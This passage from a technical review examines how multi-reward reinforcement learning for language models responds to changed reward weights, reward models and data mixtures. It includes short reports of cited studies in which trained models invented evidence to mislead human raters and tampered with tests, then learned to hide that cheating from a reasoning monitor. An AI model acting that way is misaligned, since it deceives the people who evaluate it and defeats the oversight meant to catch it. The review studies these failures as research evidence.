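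GDPO gives full influence even to a goal that the model has nearly mastered. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes this by reducing the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. Each weight wₖ becomes wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ, where sₖ is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the available range and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With equal initial weights and γ = 0.75, a format reward averaging 0.99 gets about 4% of the weight of a correctness reward averaging 0.3.

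### Better averages and lower sensitivity

Most tests of these methods ask whether the trained model scores higher, not whether it would stay similar after a small change to a reward:

| Method | What it rescales | Main tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CorrGRPO | The total, by the correlations between rewards | Code, tool calling and resistance to attacks, on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| DVAO | The total, by the sum of the rewards' spreads | Mathematics with a length limit, and tool use |
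| RDPO | Each reward, then their correlations | Four tasks at once, on Meituan's LongCat-Flash |
| Saturation-aware weighting | Each reward, by its spread and its remaining room for improvement | Mathematics and code, with some repeated runs and a test of corrupted rewards |

Hu and colleagues report some large gains for CorrGRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it passed all the tests on 24.1% of programming problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. CorrGRPO pushes in the same direction as GRPO within each group, so this gain would have to come from the strength of the updates and the balance between prompts, or ordinary variation between runs. Other gains are tiny. On one tool-calling test, two of the three models improved by 1.4 percentage points, which matches one more correct answer out of 71. Bai and colleagues report that RDPO improved instruction following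 and writing while staying broadly competitive in reasoning and code.

Comparisons between methods do not carry over well from one paper to another. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a length limit. Its average accuracy was 42.2% with DVAO, 39.0% with a plain sum and 13.4% with GDPO, below the 25.8% it scored before training. Separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8%, so the batch step appears to have caused the collapse. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, some runs failed to converge without that step. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, where GDPO scored higher than DVAO, at 42.6% against 40.0%.

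Wang and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it includes repeated runs. Saturation-aware weighting averaged 49.9% over two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. SAW, a competing method that bases its weights on how variable each reward is relative to its mean, averaged 47.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With so few runs, the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The model scored 47.8% before training, although its answers were more than twice as long as after training. The gap was clearer on a separate evaluation with three runs per method, at 53.3% against 51.0%, with standard deviations below one point.

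The same paper also has the most direct test of sensitivity. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness and length, but set the length reward to zero for a fixed, arbitrary 10% or 30% of possible answers. They compared each model's correctness with that of a model trained from the same seed on the intact reward:

| Method | Change with 10% corrupted | Change with 30% corrupted |
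| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPO | −0.2 points | −5.9 points |
| SAW | −0.4 points | −2.3 points |
| DVAO | −0.2 points | −10.2 points |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.25 | −0.1 points | −2.7 points |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | +0.1 points | −2.1 points |

Corrupting 10% of the length rewards barely affected average correctness with any method, although it may have changed individual answers. At 30%, DVAO lost almost all its gains from training, probably because the corruption increased the spread of the length reward and DVAO gives more influence to rewards with a larger spread. If nearly all answers had earned the full length reward before, zeroing 30% of those rewards at random would raise their spread from almost nothing to 0.46. GRPO shares this weakness in principle, but the test did not include it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between SAW and the saturation-aware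 versions mean little, but DVAO's loss is large enough to take seriously.

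## Experiments that change a reward model or its weight

Wang and colleagues corrupted a reward on purpose, but laboratories more often change a reward model because they think they have improved it. Xu tested a change of this kind on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. Xu trained the model by reinforcement learning on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each class. Two runs, Model-1 and Model-2, used the same prompts in the same proportions. They differed only in the safety reward model, which Xu says was slightly modified between them.

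Xu tested both models on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training prompts, and describes the differences as significant and widespread but gives no figures for them in the discussion. Xu also doesn't report how much the reward model's scores changed, so "slight" may describe the modification to the safety model rather than its effect on the scores. Xu could easily have measured that effect by scoring a few thousand answers with both versions of the safety model, then reporting the largest difference, the average difference and the share of answer pairs whose ranking reversed.

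Near-ties explain the human-values results less easily than the safety results. The safety model scored only the safety prompts, so human-values prompts had the same reward function in both runs, and the ideal answer to a prompt clearly in that class did not change. Any difference in the human-values results must have come from parameters the classes share, prompts that could belong to either class, or ordinary variation between runs. Xu's theorems apply only to the ambiguous prompts. Neither run trained on the benchmark questions, so the training rewards do not determine the best answers to them.

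Xu reports no repeated runs, but did try a second training framework, VeRL, and found training curves and final performance comparable to those of the main one. If benchmark scores barely changed between frameworks, a visible gap between Model-1 and Model-2 would be less likely to be due to chance. But Xu gives no figures for the framework comparison either.

The near-tie explanation also implies that answers should change mostly on prompts where two kinds of answer had nearly equal scores before the modification, which Xu could have checked. If answers changed just as often on prompts with a clear winner, shared parameters or noise would be the more likely cause. Without that check, the experiment is a useful case report of a large change after a reward update, but weak evidence about the mechanism.

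### Reward models that differ only by random seed

Best-of-n selection allows reward models to be compared without noise from policy training. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. If two reward models select different answers from the same set, the difference must come from the reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used this method on a large set of nearly identical reward models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The average accuracies on held-out data, with standard deviations, were:

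| Parameters | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency of summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Anyone choosing a reward model by accuracy would treat the 25 as interchangeable. Yet on Reddit summaries and dialogue, at every size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different answer out of 16 more than half the time. (Two models choosing at random would pick a different answer 94% of the time, so they do agree on a good deal.)

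Some of this disagreement is harmless. When scored by a larger reward model, the summaries that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Reward models can therefore disagree about the best summary and still all pick good ones, as one would expect if several of the 16 were about equally good.

The reward models also tended to overrate the answers they scored highest. Some overrating is unavoidable when picking a maximum. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean when scored by the model that picked it, but only 1.41 above when scored by another model whose correlation with the first is 0.8. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the drop in score between the two models was much larger when they had different pretraining seeds than when only the fine-tuning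 seed differed, so models with the same pretraining must share some errors. The larger reward models showed the same pattern.

They trained policies by reinforcement learning and, every 2,000 steps, sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those that human raters compared, so the reward models have to extrapolate. Two versions of a reward model can therefore agree closely on a policy's answers at the start of training but disagree on its answers at the end.

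One result from Eisenstein and colleagues comes close to showing reward models breaking a tie in the preference data by accident. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both the answers raters preferred and those they rejected, so the data gave no reason to favour lists. The researchers trained a policy on each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. Three of the policies ended up writing lists in roughly half their answers, while the other two did so at different rates. This large change in style came from a difference between reward models that an accuracy test would miss. However, the researchers trained only one policy per reward model, so chance in policy training may account for part of the change.

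### What averaging reward models fixes

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different errors. But a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. One model's 3 may correspond to another's 8, and the lowest or median of such scores would be meaningless. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

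Averaging the scores of five 3-billion-parameter reward models raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 85.3% with a single model to 87.3% when the five differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90% when they differed in pretraining seed. This order would make sense if models that share a pretraining seed make more similar errors, because averaging reduces correlated errors less. Averaging five independent errors of equal size makes the typical error 55% smaller, but only 23% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

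Reinforcement learning produced a similar ranking. With single reward models, the larger judge's score often fell while the training reward kept rising. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, this happened only at the smallest size. A separate language model that had not seen the human comparisons detected more of these failures, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the reward models misses some of them.

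Ensembles didn't fix errors that all their members shared. Training on the average of the five dialogue models still produced lists in about half the answers. Training with an ensemble that judged summary quality doubled both the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the source. An ensemble trained for factual consistency led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

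Taking the mean also helps a laboratory that updates its reward models one at a time. Replacing one of five members with a version whose scores differ by at most ε changes the mean by at most ε/5, but can change the minimum by as much as ε if the replaced member gave the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the quality of the trained policies but did not check whether two different ensembles train similar policies, so it is unclear how much the mean stabilizes training in practice.

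Coste and colleagues, who worked at about the same time but used synthetic labels instead of human ones, were more optimistic about ensembles. Later methods reduced the computing resources that ensembles need, either by fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters for each member or by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, these methods varied only the fine-tuning, so errors inherited from pretraining remain.

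### Accuracy is not enough

Equally accurate reward models can also train a policy at different speeds, because training is slow when the policy's answers get nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread of these scores by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is 10 times longer. The actual time can grow faster than the limit. For two equally likely answers whose scores differ by d, the variance is d²/4. Making d ten times smaller cuts the variance by a factor of 100, which raises the limit 4.6-fold, but training takes ten times as long in the idealised case of very small steps.

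A second theorem shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training on one that gets almost every pair wrong. Suppose there are N possible answers, and a reward model scores one excellent answer far above the rest but ranks all the others in reverse. It gets N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs right, an accuracy of 2/N, or 0.2% for 1,000 answers, yet training on it still leads to the excellent answer. The theorem assumes that each answer's probability has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a neural network, but the paper reports experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters that fit the theory. In some of them, training on a reward model gave better results than training on the true reward, because the reward model's scores were further apart.

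The effect also depends on the starting policy, so the same change to a reward model could have a large effect on one language model and hardly any on another. If a reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answers B and C a score of 0, a policy that writes A and B half the time each has a reward variance of 0.25. A policy that writes only B and C has a reward variance of zero, so the reward model gives it no training signal.

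A modified reward model can therefore change the trained policy without breaking a tie. A laboratory could replace its safety model with a more accurate one and get a less safe language model after the same number of steps, because the new scores lie too close together. This could also explain the gap between Xu's two models. Xu's runs divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels a uniform change of scale, but the modified safety model may still have differed from the original in which answers it separated. Longer training would help distinguish the explanations. If the two safety models differ only in how fast the policy learns from them, the policies should grow more alike over time, but if the best answers have changed, the gap should persist.

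### Turning down the weight on length

Changing a weight is a better-controlled experiment than retraining a reward model because the size of the change is known exactly. Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

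On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 85.6% of answers exceeded the length limit before training. With equal weights, this fell to 2.1% after GRPO and 0.2% after GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed these shares by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points respectively for GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 for GDPO. These changes amount to between one and six of the 480 answers (16 for each of 30 problems). The share of answers over the limit was clearly higher only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

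At equal weights, a long correct answer and a short wrong one earn the same total, 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 breaks this tie in favour of the correct answer, but almost nothing changed. This is consistent with the theorems, because only a tie for the highest total can make the optimal policy jump, and a short correct answer earns more than either of these.

A better guide is how much the extra tokens help. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability s if it stays within the limit and l if it doesn't. With length weight w, short answers earn s + w on average and long ones earn l, so long answers earn more only if w is below a critical weight of l − s. At a weight of 0.5, the extra tokens would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, but more will at 0.25. If most critical weights lie below 0.5,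 that would explain the flat response followed by a clear change.

Liu and colleagues attribute the flat response to a difference in difficulty, because the model learns to be brief long before it learns to be correct. In their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward was almost at its maximum after about 100 steps. After that, hardly any answers differed in length reward, and under GRPO, changing the weight on a reward that hardly varies has little effect.

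They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. Short answers now earn s(1 + w) on average, so the critical weight becomes l/s − 1. For four invented problems, the two rules compare as follows:

| Success if short | Success if long | Critical weight, plain length reward | Critical weight, only if correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
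| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Under the plain reward, short answers are best for all four problems at every weight that Liu and colleagues tried. Under the conditional reward, the critical weights are spread out, so each cut in the weight makes long answers best for a few more problems. This fits their results, in which the share of answers over the limit rose steadily as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, for both training methods. The conditional reward made the effect of changing the weight more predictable, but not smaller.

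The condition itself also changed the trained models a good deal. On AIME, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, halving the weight on the length reward changed the share of overlong answers by 0.2 percentage points, while making the same reward conditional on a correct answer changed it by 27. The condition removes a full point of reward from every short wrong answer, so it is twice as large a change as halving the weight by the maximum-difference measure. This twofold difference is far too small to explain the gap in results. It matters more that wrong answers no longer get any reward for being short.

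The sweep appears to have only one run per setting. The flat part still suggests that this share varies little by chance, because runs at three different weights gave similar results. However, the shares were already near zero and had little room to fall, so other aspects of the answers could have varied more.

### Adding a whole reward

Liu and colleagues also made a much larger change. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding the share of tests passed and adding a length reward for programs that passed them all. In a separate run, they added a third reward of 1 for any program that ran without errors. The results with GRPO, on four sets of programming problems, were:

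| Problems | Tests passed | Answers over the length limit | Programs with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.1% | 5.2% → 11.2% | 25.0% → 20.3% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.6% | 14.2% → 19.3% | 14.1% → 3.9% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 69.5% | 18.1% → 16.9% | 7.0% → 2.5% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 44.4% | 11.8% → 14.7% | 37.7% → 30.0% |

The new reward could add a full point to an answer, as much as passing every test. Errors, which it was meant to reduce, became rarer on all four sets. The share of tests passed moved by at most 2.4 points, and length violations rose on three sets, by up to 6 points. So a change far too large to be called small mainly altered the behaviour it targeted, with moderate side effects. Many individual programs could have switched between passing and failing without moving these averages much, but the averages are evidence against the idea that any change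 to a set of rewards is likely to produce a very different model.

In *PROBE* (2026), changing a reward's weight had even less effect. Its researchers trained a language model to audit whether AI agents that use tools comply with a set of 20 rules, and measured how many of the rules the audits covered. Varying the weight of one training reward, for plausibility, over a fourfold range changed coverage by at most one rule, and halving the weight left exactly the same 10 rules covered. The only change that clearly affected coverage was replacing the separate credit for each rule with a general reward for diversity. As in the mathematics experiment, what was rewarded mattered more than the exact weight. But the test used only 50 episodes, and a count of rules would miss changes in how the model conducts its audits.

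### The published cases that Xu reinterprets

Xu also interprets other groups' experiments as examples of incomplete rewards, broken ties and jumping policies. Most of these experiments do not involve a small change to a reward.

The length penalty of Aggarwal and Welleck subtracts 0.3 from the reward for a miss of 1,000 tokens, and only answers within about 33 tokens of the requested length lose less than 0.01. The outcome doesn't look like a jump either, since the trained model adjusts to the length users request in the prompt, answering directly when the budget is small and checking its own work when the budget is large. According to Xu, the model was also more accurate than a baseline that cuts off reasoning at a fixed limit.

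The loss of instruction following that Fu and colleagues found involves no change of reward at all. They compared models before and after training on correctness. The changes, in percentage points averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Model | Answers that met every instruction | Share of instructions met | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.5 | −3.3 | +13.4 |
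| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.5 | −5.9 | +14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −1.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.9 | −0.9 | +11.9 |

All four models got worse at following instructions, so the decline is probably real, but three of them lost less than 2 points on the strict measure. The largest loss was in the model that had been best at following instructions and so had the most to lose. This looks more like the gradual loss of an unrewarded skill than a jump. Xu suggests adding a reward for following instructions to break the tie among correct answers. Training one model with that reward and one without it would be a good test of the theory, especially if the new reward had a very small weight.

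Wen and colleagues' study of persuasive wrong answers has the same limitation. They trained a language model on a reward model that had learned from human preferences. Human evaluators' ratings of the language model's performance rose by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8. The trained model invented evidence, argued consistently from false premises and wrote unreadable code that passed superficial checks. Xu describes this as a leap from a faithful style to a sophistical one. But comparing the model before and after training cannot show whether the change was sudden, or how a slightly different reward model would have affected the result. The experiment is strong evidence that a flawed reward can train a policy to mislead people, though that could happen even if policies always changed smoothly with their rewards.

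OpenAI's coding experiments, reported by Baker and colleagues, fit the theory best. When the reward depended only on passing tests, the model learned to tamper with the tests. The researchers then added a penalty whenever a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected cheating. The model passed tests honestly somewhat more often, but it also learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught it. Before the penalty, open and concealed cheating earned the same reward, so in principle even a tiny penalty on open cheating would make concealed cheating the better option.

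Xu acknowledges that nobody knows the effective size of the penalty, and argues that in the theory the direction of a change matters more than its size. This is right for an exact tie, but with a near-tie the change must also exceed half the gap. None of these experiments measured the gap, so an ordinary strong incentive could explain a large shift in behaviour after a change of unknown size as easily as a near-tie could.

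## Experiments that change the training data

Xu also trained a third model, Model-3, with the same reward models as Model-1 but slightly different data. Before training it, Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to label as either "unsafe" or "normal".

Rewards are likely to conflict on such prompts, because the label helps determine which reward model scores the answers. If similar questions fall into both classes, like the nine versions of the car-door question, removing a few of them could change which answer is best.

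Xu calls the difference between Model-1 and Model-3 large, but again gives no figures in the discussion. The change to the training was small. Xu's runs went through the data once, in batches of 128 prompts, so the missing prompts would have filled about one and a half batches.

However, removing prompts can also change which of the remaining prompts share a batch, and that alone makes two runs diverge. Removing 200 prompts at random would control for this, but Xu does not report such a run.

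Another weakness is that both of Xu's comparisons use Model-1 as the baseline. If Model-1 was an unusual run, Model-2 and Model-3 would both differ from it a lot, even if neither change mattered. Comparing Model-2 with Model-3 would help check this. They differ in both the safety reward model and the data, so if their scores were similar, Model-1 would probably be the unusual one.

### Dropping a dataset or changing the ratio

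Larger changes to the data are less useful for testing the theory, because they can have large effects even when the model responds smoothly. Xu cites *MoDoMoDo* (2025), in which Liang and colleagues trained a model that handles both images and text on a mixture of datasets with different rewards. Dropping a single dataset, such as the science questions in ScienceQA, changed scores on other tests by large and uneven amounts. Xu treats this as only suggestive, because it is unclear how much dropping a dataset changes the effective reward.

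Shrinking a dataset leaves the ideal answers to its unambiguous prompts unchanged, but dropping it entirely means its reward no longer applies, so even a theory without near-ties would predict a change.

Liang and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts the results of training from the mixture. When such predictions are accurate, they are evidence against jumps, because a curve fitted to results at shares of 20% and 40% can predict the result at 30% only if nothing abrupt happens in between. Xu describes the effects in *MoDoMoDo* as non-linear, but a non-linear effect can still be smooth. For example, if a score equals 40 + 60p(1 − p), where p is a domain's share, the score rises from 40 to 55 and falls back to 40 as p goes from 0 to 1. Changing the share by one percentage point never moves the score by more than 0.6.

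To tell a jump from a smooth effect, researchers can bring two mixtures closer together. If halving the distance between the mixtures roughly halves the difference in results, the effect is smooth. A jump keeps its size as long as the mixtures lie on opposite sides of it. Chance differences between runs don't shrink either, so the test needs several runs of each mixture.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on three mixtures of mathematics and chat prompts, in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used a learned reward model for chat. Mathematics scores rose steadily with the share of mathematics prompts, although even the 9:1 mixture scored lower than training on mathematics alone. Chat scores showed no simple relationship to the mixture.

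With gaps of 40 percentage points between mixtures, this sweep cannot show whether anything jumped. The irregular chat scores could reflect near-ties, useful transfer from mathematics, or chance. The individual chat tests give a better idea of what changed:

| Training | Mathematics average | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Chat average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | −27.1 | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.3 |
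| Chat only | 54.8 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
| Equal mixture | 58.9 | 47.1 | 26.2 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Equal mixture with modular surgery | 60.0 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 44.2 | 50.6 |

The equal mixture did slightly better than chat-only training on WildBench, which is scored from −100 to 100, and nearly as well on creative writing. It lost 31 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether a reply beats a reference reply, and this accounts for the whole drop in the chat average. A model that had become generally worse at conversation would probably have scored lower on all three tests, so a change in style that AlpacaEval's judge scored lower would explain the pattern better. Breaking a near-tie could produce such a specific change, but raising the share of mathematics from zero to half is a very large intervention.

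### Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

Cai and colleagues attribute the losses from mixing to gradient conflict, in which the step that most improves one domain makes another worse. Suppose a model has two parameters. Mathematics improves fastest when the parameters change by m = (2, 0), and chat improves fastest when they change by c = (−1, 1). For a small step, each domain's gain is proportional to the inner product of its direction with the step. Since m · c = −2, a step for one domain alone harms the other. Plain mixing takes the step m + c = (1, 1), so mathematics gains 2, compared with 4 from its own step, and chat gains nothing.

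Gradient surgery, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

m′ = m − (m · c / ‖c‖²) · c = (1, 1)

c′ = c − (c · m / ‖m‖²) · m = (0, 1).

The new step is m′ + c′ = (1, 2). Mathematics still gains 2, and chat now gains 1. If the inner product is positive, surgery changes neither direction.

The example also shows how surgery could affect sensitivity to the mixture. The table gives the gains when the chat direction has a weight of 1, 2 or 3:

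| Weight on chat | Plain mixing: mathematics | Plain mixing: chat | Surgery: mathematics | Surgery: chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under plain mixing, the effect on mathematics changes gradually from a gain to a loss as the weight on chat rises. A reward's covariance with the combined score changes in a similar way when several rewards apply to one answer. With surgery, mathematics gains the same amount at every weight because c′ is at right angles to m. Surgery could therefore make training less sensitive to data shares, but Cai and colleagues' main comparison uses only one mixture, so it does not test this.

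The paper's new method applies surgery separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. Suppose the inner product is −4 in one module, which indicates a conflict, and +3 in another, which does not. The total is −1, so surgery on the whole model would alter the step in both modules, while modular surgery alters only the first. Modular surgery added 163 seconds to a run of about 30 hours.

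On the two-domain mixture, modular surgery raised the average over all tests from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 for a Llama model of similar size. For Qwen, most of the gain in chat came from AlpacaEval, where the score recovered from 26.2 to 59.3. But when Cai and colleagues added a third domain, instruction following, Qwen scored 49.3 on chat with plain mixing, and surgery's overall lead shrank to 0.4 points. Either the extra data repaired the chat results almost as well as surgery had, or the first mixed run was unlucky. (Llama still gained 5.3 points from surgery with three domains.)

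Tests by other groups had mixed results. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs per method on five domains. Modular surgery beat GRPO by 1.1 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.2 on an 8-billion-parameter one, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.7 points. On Llama, it scored 0.2 points lower than GRPO. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that surgery raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowered that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 35.1 to 32.7. The smaller model's code score fell from 21.2 to 8.8.

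One possible reason for these modest results is that gradients from different domains seldom conflict much. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on different tasks changes few parameters, and in nearly perpendicular directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks causes severe conflicts. They attribute the small interference to normalising the advantages and training on the model's own answers. Yu and colleagues also found a total effect close to zero but, as noted earlier, it came from large helpful and harmful effects that nearly cancelled out.

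Lin and colleagues argue that comparing gradients at a single step misses some of the damage. They repeatedly gave the same copy of Qwen3-4B one update on mathematics and then one on chat. The two gradients were compatible in nine of the 16 repetitions, but in some of those nine the chat update still substantially harmed mathematics. They found a better predictor in backtracking, their term for when the second update raises the probability of a token that the first had lowered. Its rank correlation with damage was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69), compared with −0.19 for the alignment of the gradients. Backtracking is still only a promising lead, because it accounts for about a sixth of the variation in ranks and the updates covered only 2.5% of the model's parameters.

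### Joint training against separate training

A more direct way to measure interference is to compare a jointly trained model with specialists, each trained on a single domain. *To Mix or To Merge* does this for Qwen3-4B-Base, after supervised fine-tuning, and Yu and colleagues do it for Qwen3-8B. The table shows how many points the joint model gained or lost relative to the specialist for each domain:

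| Domain | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +3.3 | −4.1 |
| Code | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| Science | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Tool use | +1.6 | −5.4 |
| Instruction following | +2.1 | Not included |
| Safety | Not included | −0.2 |

The losses in the second column are probably real. The joint model averaged 52.7 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0, while the specialists averaged 55.5. Lin and colleagues also found clear gaps between joint and single-domain training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code.

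In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. They used reinforcement learning to train these models to judge mathematics, code and safety. On one benchmark, the model trained jointly on these domains chose correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for specialists trained on single domains. Adding safety data to a mixture of mathematics and code lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.0 points. Changing a reward model's training data could therefore unintentionally alter its judgments in other domains, and those changes could affect the language model trained with it.

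*To Mix or To Merge* may have found so little interference partly because its model had already learned from 14 million worked examples covering mathematics, science, code, chat and tool use. Cai and colleagues started from a base model, which had to learn to reason at length and hold a conversation during reinforcement learning. A model that already answers in a suitable form in every domain has less to change. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues found gaps in Qwen3-4B, which had also been trained on worked examples.

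The effect of mixing also depends on which domains are mixed. All five domains in *To Mix or To Merge* have answers that a program can check, and several of them reward careful reasoning. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on an equal mixture scored 2.4 points below the specialist in mathematics and 9.9 points below the specialist in chat. Long, conversational replies that score well under a learned reward model may have little in common with worked solutions. However, Yu and colleagues found losses of 4 to 5 points in mathematics and code without any chat data, so chat is not the only source of interference.

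Training length also affects the comparison. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400. The joint model therefore saw each tool-use prompt about 1.5 times, compared with about 5 times for the tool-use specialist, yet it still scored higher. When each specialist trained for 200 steps, so that both approaches used the same total number of steps, the joint model led by 4.15 points on average. A study that gave every specialist as many steps as the whole joint run would favour the specialists, even if the domains did not interfere with each other.

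The choice of baseline can also make a loss hard to see. On a set of hard science questions, the joint model scored 53.6%, almost the same as the science specialist's 53.8%. But the best specialist on these questions was the mathematics one, which scored 58.5%, almost 5 points above the joint model.

That result is also an example of training in one domain improving scores in another, and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports more examples. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its score on the same science test from 57.2 to 61.8. Training it on science raised its score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 53.1 to 57.4. In both cases, the score on a standard test of instruction following changed by at most 0.3 points.

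Even the clear losses are weak evidence of instability. In a mixture of five equal domains, each domain makes up 20% of the training data, compared with 100% for its specialist. If the average loss of 2.9 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment built up evenly over that range, changing a domain's share by one percentage point would change its score by about 0.04 points, far less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The loss might instead occur at a few thresholds, but comparing only the two ends of the range cannot reveal them.

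### Combining specialists after training

Specialists are useful in practice only if developers can combine them. *To Mix or To Merge* compares several ways of doing this, averaged over nine tests:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Plain average of the specialists' parameters | 53.7 |
| Ties merging | 61.0 |
| Distillation from the specialists | 61.6 |
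| Joint training | 61.2 |

Plain averaging of the specialists' parameters worked badly. Ties merging drops the smaller parameter changes and resolves cases where specialists moved a parameter in opposite directions, and these two steps were enough to bring the merged model close to the best result. Cai and colleagues also found that plain averaging worked badly. Their averaged Qwen model scored a respectable 59.6 in mathematics but only 6.9 in chat.

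Distillation worked slightly better than merging but took more compute. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, training five 4-billion-parameter specialists took 5,220 GPU hours, and distilling them into one model took another 741. Joint training took 3,042 GPU hours.

Su and colleagues' results favour distillation more strongly. Their student model writes its own critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain scores every token. Over 12 tests, the student averaged 79.5%, compared with 79.1% for the specialists in their own domains. Adding safety data lowered the student's accuracy on mathematics by 1.0 point, a third of the drop under joint training.

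Part of that success depended on correcting an accidental imbalance in the training data. Critiques of mathematics answers were so long that they made up 63% of all tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. The training loss was averaged over tokens, so mathematics had the most influence whatever its share of the prompts. Su and colleagues reweighted the tokens to give each domain its intended share. Without this correction, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, but 0.1 points higher on mathematics. A substantial change in the weights thus had moderate effects on the domains that lost influence, which is consistent with a smooth response.

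In principle, separate training also limits the effect of a changed reward model or dataset. If a laboratory changes its safety data, it can retrain the safety specialist and leave the others unchanged. The distillation targets then stay the same on prompts from every other domain, although the student could still change on those prompts because it shares parameters between domains. None of these papers tested whether two students distilled from slightly different specialists end up more alike than two jointly trained models.

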